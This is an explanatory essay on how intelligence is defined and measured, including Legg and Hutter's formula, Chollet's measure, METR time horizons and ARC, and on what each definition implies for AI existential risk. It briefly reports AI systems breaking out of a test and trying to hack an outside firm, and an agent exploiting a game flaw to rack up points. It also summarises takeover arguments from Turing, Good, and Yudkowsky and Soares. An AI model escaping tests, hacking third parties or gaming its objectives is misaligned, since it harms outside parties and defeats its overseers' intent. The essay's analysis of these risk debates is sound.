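# Defining Intelligence: Whether Machines Can Have It, and What the Answer Means for AI Risk

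## The question and its terms

Since the first electronic computers were built, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about what intelligence is and whether a machine could have it. For decades the answer had little practical importance. It began to matter more as artificial intelligence (AI) improved, because many people who think AI is nothing to fear argue that machines are not really intelligent, or that a computer only does what someone programmed it to do. If this reasoning is sound, the definition of intelligence is enough to rule out a whole class of disasters.

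Two opinion pieces start from the same premise and reach opposite conclusions. Briggs, in a Substack post offering ten reasons not to fear AI, writes that computer models "are not intelligent", have no consciousness, will or intellect, and can only copy and follow pre-set rules. He sees "not a chance" that they are an existential threat, though he thinks people can misuse them and worries about those with the power to surveil everyone else.

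An essay published in Savage Minds in autumn 2026, and in Random Lengths News as *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026), also says that AI "is not intelligent at all". The essayist was answering Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic and who, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. The essayist thinks Coxon is worried about the wrong danger, and argues that people are handing decisions to systems that cannot distinguish true claims from often-repeated ones, a reliance that "will drive our destruction". For example, a con artist claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and when his victims checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the story because he had spread the claim across the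 internet. Lawyers have also filed briefs citing cases that an AI made up.

Neither conclusion follows from the premise alone. Briggs's conclusion also requires that only a thing with a mind could do harm on that scale without a person directing it, and the essayist's requires that people will keep trusting unintelligent machines with things that matter. Either claim could be true or false whatever "intelligent" means.

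### Three questions that people run together

What is intelligence? Can a machine have it? Does the danger from machines depend on the answer? These are different kinds of questions, though people often argue as if settling one settled the rest. The first is about a concept, and people can partly settle it by choosing how to use a word. The second depends on the concept chosen and on facts about machines, so two people who agree on every fact may still give different answers. The third is about causes: what would a machine have to be able to do to cause a catastrophe, and does that require intelligence in the chosen sense?

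One sign that the questions are separate is that every combination of answers has somebody to voice it. Coxon fears machines because they may become far more intelligent than people. Briggs is calm because they are not intelligent, and the Savage Minds essayist is alarmed for the same reason. The remaining combination, intelligent and therefore safe, turns up in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, whose author speculates that a true intelligence might see that it depends on power stations, chip factories and technicians, and so would not destroy the people who run them. (He offers this as a possibility only, and grants that the danger of a machine outwitting its makers is a fair thing to worry about.)

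The same event can be called intelligent or stupid, depending on the definition. The Savage Minds essayist describes AI systems at OpenAI that broke out of a test and tried to hack into an outside firm, and takes this as proof of stupidity because the systems failed to follow basic instructions. Someone who defines intelligence as skill at reaching a goal would call the same systems clever and disobedient, but the problem for the outside firm is the same under either definition.

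### The vocabulary

Both pieces are mainly about language models, and their denials are easier to understand if you know how one works. In a hand-written program, such as a tax calculator, a person writes the rules of behaviour. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts a little at a time until the outputs fit a body of data or earn a high score. A language model is a trained model for text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Developers first adjust the numbers so that these predictions fit a huge amount of existing writing, then adjust them further to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate as good.

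The Savage Minds essayist calls such systems "autocomplete", which accurately describes how they produce text. The word doesn't explain what has to happen inside them for the predictions to be good, and the serious disagreement is about that. Engineers say that a model "learns" while it is being fitted. Briggs rejects the word. He writes that fitting a model is like filling cups of several sizes with water, and nobody would say the cups had learned to hold it.

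An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting and responding to what happens. Developers commonly build one by connecting a language model to other software. The model produces a command, the software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as more text. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Calling a system an agent in this sense does not imply that it has free will. When Briggs writes that models have no "agency", he means something closer to having a will of one's own. He could be right about that, and agents in the engineers' sense could still send emails and run code.

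Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can perform most human mental tasks at about the human level. The exact threshold is in dispute. Live Science requires consistent reasoning, long-term planning and reliable performance outside the material a system was trained on, and treats some AI executives' claims to have already reached AGI as contentious. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) defines AGI more loosely, as systems that "match or surpass human intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

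Bostrom also supplied the usual definition of existential risk, which the sceptical essay *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat* quotes before disputing that AI poses one. The definition covers the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy that life's potential. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not meet it. The Savage Minds essayist uses the term more loosely, calling the quiet damage done by bad software "the true existential threat", but fabricated case law and a deceived fraud victim fall far short of Bostrom's definition. The two opinion pieces therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, because Briggs denies a risk of extinction, while most of the essayist's evidence concerns harms that Briggs never ruled out.

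Consciousness, the term that causes the most trouble, refers to felt experience, such as whether a creature feels pain or whether there is anything it is like to be that creature. Intelligence, on nearly any account, concerns what a creature can work out or get done. A newborn baby presumably feels a good deal but solves very few problems, and hardly anyone thinks a chess computer feels anything, though it solves hard problems. Briggs lists consciousness, sentience, self-awareness, will and intelligence together and denies that machines have any of them. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* similarly claims that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because "it lacks a mind".

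Some frightened people surely have imagined a human-like mind inside the machine, as sceptics often suspect, but the written case for existential risk doesn't depend on one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out that case before criticising it. The outline starts with systems more capable than any human, not with feelings, and then considers whether those systems would be goal-directed. A reply to one sceptic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that one of the points writers on AI safety repeat most is never to project human mental properties onto an AI, and that many of them worry precisely because a machine's mind might be nothing like ours.

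Understanding here means grasping what words or symbols mean, as opposed to handling them correctly by their form alone. Capability means what a system can reliably do, regardless of how it does it or whether it understands. Briggs and Coxon could in principle agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

### The psychologists never settled it

The Savage Minds essayist also argues that the prospect of AGI is suspect when "we cannot even agree on what intelligence is". The premise is true, and the disagreement is much older than AI.

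In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in which psychologists discussed the nature of intelligence. Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", while Colvin preferred "the capacity to learn". These definitions can give different results when applied to machines. A pocket calculator has some intellect under Thorndike's definition, because it responds correctly to arithmetic problems, but none under Colvin's, because it cannot learn. Terman warned against a third option, defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests on a particular scale.

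Colvin also argued that a vocabulary test shows what schoolchildren have already learned, and that it shows their capacity to learn only if they all had the same opportunity to pick up the words. By that reasoning, if a language model that had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime got the same score as a twelve-year-old, the result would not show that the two had an equal capacity to learn.

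In *What Is Intelligence?* (Sternberg, 1986), some two dozen scholars answered the question again, and one chapter compared their definitions with those of 1921. One contributor titled his essay "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after the creature that Winnie-the-Pooh hunts and never catches.

The nearest thing to a joint definition of intelligence came in 1994, during a public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ that critics said rested on outdated, pseudoscientific ideas. Gottfredson (1994) drafted *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement of what she took to be the accepted findings. The *Wall Street Journal* printed it with 52 signatures, including hers, and the journal *Intelligence* reprinted it in 1997. It defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning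 quickly. The signatories held that different types of intelligence tests all measure the same thing, whereas Thorndike had written in 1921 that it contradicted everything known about the intellect to assume the tests measured some general power that determined a person's ability in every kind of intellectual task.

Of the 131 people Gottfredson invited to sign the statement, 100 replied by the deadline and 52 signed. Of the 48 who declined, 7 said the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 said they did not know whether it did, and 30 gave other reasons, including worries about their funding or about being associated with the other signatories. Only four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. The replies suggest that many specialists found one broad description of intelligence acceptable, and that a few did not think the concept was useful. But they were not a poll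 of the profession, because Gottfredson chose the invitees and gave them no chance to revise the text.

The lack of an agreed definition does not count much against AGI. Engineers built working steam engines while physicists still disagreed about what heat was. Thorndike thought that people sorting examples of behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, and would disagree only when they tried to make the division absolute. But the disagreement does make it hard to say when a machine has reached AGI, which is a problem for anyone whose promise or prediction depends on that moment.

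### An old worry

Fear of intelligent machines is at least as old as the attempt to build them. Taylor and Dorin trace one strand of it to Samuel Butler, an English author who read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after arriving in New Zealand in 1859. In 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a pseudonymous letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", whose starting point was the rapid development of machinery. He later worked the idea into his satirical novel *Erewhon*.

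Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, had Butler in mind when he spoke on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. The talk, Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, disputes the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. Turing imagined a fairly simple machine that records its choices and their results, and consults the record when it has to choose again. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about how the machine works inside teaches it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Such machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Before long, he thought, they would "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

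Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant his claim that machines would take charge. His tone is playful, and the authority he cites is a satire. He also writes "therefore" without explaining why machines that think better than people would end up controlling them.

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control, but he did not say how to make it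 docile.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value might be negative. He expected the machine to need some physical representation of meaning, because meaning makes memory and the handling of information more efficient. He listed the question of whether it could feel pain separately, as an ethical problem, and his definition doesn't depend on the answer.

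### The positions

Some researchers equate intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in many settings, by whatever means. Others judge it by how efficiently a system learns something new, or by how much of the range of human mental abilities it covers. Philosophers who follow John Searle, whom Briggs quotes, reserve the word for understanding. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell machine from person by text alone, and these philosophers would call a program that did well at it a good imitation of intelligence. Still others argue that machines will never match human performance, whatever that performance is called.

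People divide differently over whether machines could be dangerous. Some think a machine must understand what it is doing before it can pose a threat of its own, while others think capability is enough. Those who say that a computer only carries out its program expect people to stay in control of it, but their critics answer that nobody wrote out the behaviour of a trained model. Some expect greater intelligence to bring better goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, however, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on intelligence being something a machine can keep gaining, and on power increasing with it. Sceptics reply that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills and that power mostly comes from other sources. Companies and legislators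 have had to write definitions into contracts, safety rules and statutes while these disputes continue.

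## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of situations, regardless of whether the system uses neurons, hand-written rules or the numbers in a trained model. They would assess a machine the way a psychologist marks an IQ test, from the answers, without examining the brain that produced them.

There are good reasons to hold this view. People called each other clever, and dogs and crows too, for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron did, so the everyday word can hardly refer to a particular mechanism. Under a definition that required one, anything that worked differently would count as unintelligent, however well it performed. People also usually need to know about results. Someone who plays chess against a machine for money wants to know how good its moves are, rather than whether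 it has an inner life.

### How researchers have put it

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, gave an early version of this definition in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends in the face of variations, difficulties, and complexities" in its surroundings. The variations matter because a programmer who can foresee every case can write down the right response to each, leaving the machine nothing to work out.

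The same lecture makes a separate claim about mechanism, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a machine can show general intelligence only if it stores symbols and has processes that build and change structures made of them. It also holds that any such machine can show general intelligence if it is large enough and organised in the right way. Newell and Simon accepted that this hypothesis could be false, and their measure of intelligence doesn't depend on it. A trained model that achieved many different ends but contained nothing they would recognise as symbols would disprove the hypothesis and still be intelligent by their measure.

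Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine learning, wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on any particular senses, goals or hardware. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from psychologists' definitions and found that they shared an agent dealing with an outside world, success at some goal, and an ability to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They summarized these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The statement that Gottfredson drafted in 1994 lists reasoning, planning and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard these as causes of intelligence, and think other capacities, including some that humans lack, might also produce it.

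Legg and Hutter accept the odd consequences of their definition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table, and most people feel that such a machine would not really be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, they would not care how. For them, understanding has practical importance only if it improves performance, in which case their measure already reflects it. The table would be far too big to build, so Block's example is more a test of intuitions than a description of any likely machine.

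The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a shorter version in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises. Russell says that the better a machine's actions can be expected to serve its objectives, the more intelligent it is. He calls this the standard model of AI and says the field's founders borrowed it from an old idea of what makes a person's action rational.

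The word "expected" matters here, as a story in *Universal Intelligence* shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Whenever the player answers "Yes", the man hands over the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible person would keep answering "Yes", but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was more likely to succeed given what the player knew.

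Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, divide the ability to achieve goals into prediction and steering. Matthan (2025) explains in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* that a being predicts the world if it can guess what will happen before it does, and steers the world if it can carry out the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, developers train AIs to predict using a standard score, the logarithm of the probability the AI gave to what turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, a model loses one point if it gave the truth a probability of a half, two points for a quarter and ten for 1 in 1,024, so confident mistakes lose the most points.

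Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have an exact definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they point out that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. They say something about human brains explains the difference, and they call the resulting capabilities "intelligence", whatever internal processes produce them. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they also admit that they have no way to formalize their idea of generality by quantifying challenges and environments.

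Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition merges understanding with acting and so builds Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion into its premise. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The objection is a fair warning against assuming that a system that predicts well also steers well. But the definition doesn't assume that a machine able to steer would want to steer anywhere in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately, in a later chapter, that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, and that argument might fail.

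### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter tried to make generality formal. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

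The agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented mathematically as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The formula doesn't specify how the agent chooses, so it applies equally to a computer program and a person at a keyboard.

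μ stands for an environment, such as the coin game or chess, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Σ means adding up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop. The shortest program for a long random string usually has to contain the whole string, so K is high.

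Finally, 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected answer to "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

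Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 3, 5 and 10. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in the three environments, respectively, while agent B earns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9.

- A scores 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 + 0 × 1/1024, or about 0.119.
- B scores 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.9 × 1/1024, or about 0.092.

A gets the higher score, although B does far better in two of the three environments. The first environment has about four-fifths of the total weight, and B's excellent result in the third adds less than 0.001 to its score.

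Real specialized machines score badly for a similar reason. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess, but it can't do anything else, and chess is complex enough to get only a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That ranking seems right for general intelligence, but it also means that a low score would not prove a machine harmless. A machine that was superb at breaking into computers and useless at everything else could score as badly as Deep Blue.

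### The ranking depends on a choice

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The same task might take one line in a language with a built-in command for it and fifty lines in another. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that determines which programs are short.

Suppose someone switches to another reference machine, on which the three environments have K values of 6, 3 and 4. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

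| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 1/1024 | 1/16 |
| **A's score** | | | **0.119** | **0.039** |
| **B's score** | | | **0.092** | **0.177** |

B is now more than four times as intelligent as A, and the only thing that has changed is the programming language.

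Mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity usually don't worry about the choice of machine. One general-purpose machine can always imitate another with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But in the formula, each one-bit drop in K doubles an environment's weight. The third environment's K falls by six bits, which multiplies its weight by 64.

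*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how severe this problem can be. Hutter also helped invent the measure, and this paper is its most damaging critique. The paper mainly discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, treats the simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it gets the top score on the measure as long as both use the same reference machine.

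With a different reference machine, AIXI can score close to the bottom. To prove this, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. They also prove that every computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, comes close to the top score on some machine. They conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

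They also explain why the problem is worse for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so it can recover from a bad starting assumption. An agent that starts out convinced that ever leaving its routine will lead to disaster never leaves it, so it never learns that it was wrong.

Legg and Hutter had partly anticipated this. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change the ranking, and suggests allowing only simple machines. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The machines in the later proofs are certainly contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what a natural one is. You could require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one. *Nonparametric General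 Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that you would then have to choose the standard machine.

No agent outperforms another in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter show that for any agent, however foolish, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. The weights given to environments therefore still matter when judging which agent is superior.

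The reply works much better for a limited list of environments. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment on the list, and better in some, it ranks higher whatever positive weights anyone chooses. A and B could swap places only because each did better than the other in some environment. So the result rules out a single objective scale of intelligence for all conceivable worlds, but a machine could still be better than people at most of what matters in this one, which is what the worry about AI depends on.

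### K cannot be computed

Even with the reference machine settled, nobody can calculate the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to check that no shorter program does the same job. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones do.

Legg and Hutter reply that defining intelligence is different from testing for it, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern at all. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept that they might miss one. If statisticians had instead defined "random" as "passes these particular checks", someone could have built a patterned sequence that met the definition.

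Researchers have also proposed ways to approximate the score. *Universal Intelligence* suggests generating programs at random, using each as an environment, and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, conceding that the original measure was unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers a narrower set of environments and a measure of complexity that includes a program's running time, which avoids the problem of programs that never stop. These are reasonable repairs, but they require researchers to decide which environments to sample and how long to run them, which are practical versions of the choices Leike and Hutter objected to.

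### The goal comes from outside

In the formula, the environment provides the rewards, so the agent never decides what is worth pursuing. Some people think this leaves out the most important part of intelligence.

In *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, Frasca-Spada illustrates the objection with an AI agent that played the old computer game Q*bert. The agent found a flaw in the game's program and piled up points with moves that looked random to expert players. This was plainly intelligent by the goal-achieving definition, but to Frasca-Spada it looks like a mindless caricature of intelligence. She likes that the definition is inclusive enough to cover how animals and plants adapt, but she finds it too quantitative ("intelligence by the kilo") and doubts that it can accommodate Donatello's statues.

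Legg and Hutter reply in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that if an agent had no objective at all, its intelligence would have no observable consequences. They also say that a fixed reward allows many different goals. A dog may only ever want treats, but its owner can use treats to teach it all sorts of tricks. They concede that this picture is too simple, because an agent that controlled its own reward could just give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

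Frasca-Spada is right that the definition leaves out judgement about which goals are worth having, a serious gap for anyone who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence. People who use the definition to think about risk leave judgement out on purpose, because they want to ask separately what a capable machine would aim at. Some critics accuse them of switching between two senses of "intelligence", an objection that is part of the debate over whether smarter machines would have better goals. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them, but Russell does not find this reassuring because people make mistakes. The Q*bert agent, for example, got the points it was set to pursue, but whoever set it to work presumably wanted it to play the game.

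### METR's time horizons

Nobody can run Legg and Hutter's test, but people do measure how well AI systems achieve goals. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the figure that probably comes closest to Legg and Hutter's idea. METR, a non-profit testing group, updates this web page as it measures new systems.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and related technical work, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and records which ones it completes. Agents tend to succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail at tasks that take people days, so METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of one hour therefore means that the agent should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an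 hour. The agent itself may take much less time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new estimates for older models. The first four values below come from that release, and the last two from later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
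| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In the January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The exact values are less certain than the trend. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the 2025 values in the table are probably somewhat high.

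METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes this to the tasks behind the original measurements, most of which took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, too few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. Mythos Preview's true horizon could be 17 hours or several times that. In June METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but described them as not robust. It does not appear to have published a horizon for any of the stronger models released since.

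The measured time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction, its 50% horizon was about fourteen and a half hours, but its 80% horizon was about one hour. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon, while someone worried about an attacker who can try again after each failure might care more about the 50% horizon.

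Like the formula, the time horizon measures only whether a system succeeds, not how it works. METR avoids having to weight all conceivable environments by choosing tasks that people do for a living and measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. The result is easy to interpret but narrow. A model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks could be much better or much worse at running a business or winning an argument.

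### What the view implies about risk

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, any system with enough of it could be a concern, however it works inside. Briggs's remark that fitting a model is like filling cups with water describes the mechanism, so it has no bearing on whether the model is intelligent under this definition. To show that models are not intelligent in this sense, he would have to show that they fail at most tasks and will continue to fail. He could keep his own definition, but that would not protect anyone from harm caused by a capable system.

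A machine that meets this definition may warrant concern, but it is not necessarily dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares make this clear in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, where they list the further claims that their book defends: superintelligent machines would pursue goals of some kind, those goals would not be the ones anybody intended, the machines would do better by taking resources that people need to live, and they would be able to build what they needed to take them. Someone could accept the definition and reject any of these claims, because each is about how machines would behave.

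Newell and Simon, Legg and Hutter, and Russell all treat intelligence as a matter of degree, and none of their definitions specifies a level at which a machine becomes dangerous. METR's time horizons don't specify one either, because the number of hours at which a system could do serious harm would depend on the tasks, what the system had access to and who was trying to stop it.

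## Intelligence as learning, or as the range of human abilities

Legg and Hutter's formula and METR's time horizon both measure how well a system succeeds, regardless of how it acquired the ability. Two other approaches address the concern that success alone can mislead. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to do things it couldn't do before. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors do measure performance, but they require it across the whole range of human mental abilities, so a system that excels at only a few tasks doesn't count as generally intelligent.

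### Buying skill

A person who plays chess very well must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this inference fails for a chess program, because its developers can write the skill in by hand or generate as many practice games as they can pay for. He says that developers can "buy" any level of skill this way, and that the skill is little evidence of how well the system would handle a game it had never played.

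Chollet uses the same point to answer the old complaint that critics of AI move the goalposts. Whenever a program learned to play good checkers or solve simple problems, somebody would say that this wasn't really thinking. Chollet has some sympathy with the critics because, in his view, the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to make a machine play, and the program was only their product. He similarly separates the training procedure, which does the learning, from the finished network it produces. Recent language models blur this division, because a finished model can now work out the rule of a new puzzle from a few examples.

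Chollet also quotes Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition, in which he separates skill ("achieve goals") from adaptation ("in a wide range of environments"). He thinks AI researchers have spent decades rewarding skill and neglecting adaptation. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that favoured no particular species, but Chollet thinks people can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and that the only range anyone can currently assess is the tasks that matter to humans.

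### What the measure counts

In plain English, Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills" at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts learning. For each task, the measure multiplies the skill the system reaches by the difficulty of generalizing, then divides by the sum of the system's priors and experience. The overall score is an average across tasks, weighted by how much people value each one.

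The difficulty of generalizing from practice cases to a test depends on how much the shortest program that gets every practice case right would have to change to do well on the test. If it needs no change, the difficulty is zero. In Chollet's example, the practice cases label two points on a line, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true". A very short rule, that anything above zero is true, fits both points but mislabels −0.1, a test point whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

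Experience means relevant information that is new to the system. If a fast learner picks up everything useful in ten rounds of practice, further rounds don't count against it, but if a slow learner needs 100 rounds, all 100 count.

Chollet expresses difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the information in the shortest good solution. Suppose two systems both master a task whose difficulty is 0.5, both start with priors of 0.2, and full skill counts as 1. The first system needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), which is 1. The second learns less from each round and needs experience of 1.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8), which is 0.25. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent as the second, even though both end up equally good at the task.

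A machine that could do the task before any practice would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize. Chollet intends this result, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to warn of danger.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because all its components are based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable for the same reason as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Chollet also concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge is impractical. He offers the definition as a guide for research, not as the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems about right. An elderly judge, for example, may learn new software slowly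 and still be highly intelligent.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each pairing an input grid of coloured squares with an output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input and has to construct the output, including its size, without being told the rule. One puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern, and another requires sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one. An answer counts only if every square is right, although the original test allowed three attempts.

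Chollet could not measure priors and experience, so he tried to hold them roughly equal. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that psychologists think humans are born with, such as simple notions of number and geometry, and the understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words or cultural symbols. Every puzzle is different, and some remain private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

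The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-made operations. Language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In March 2025, the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

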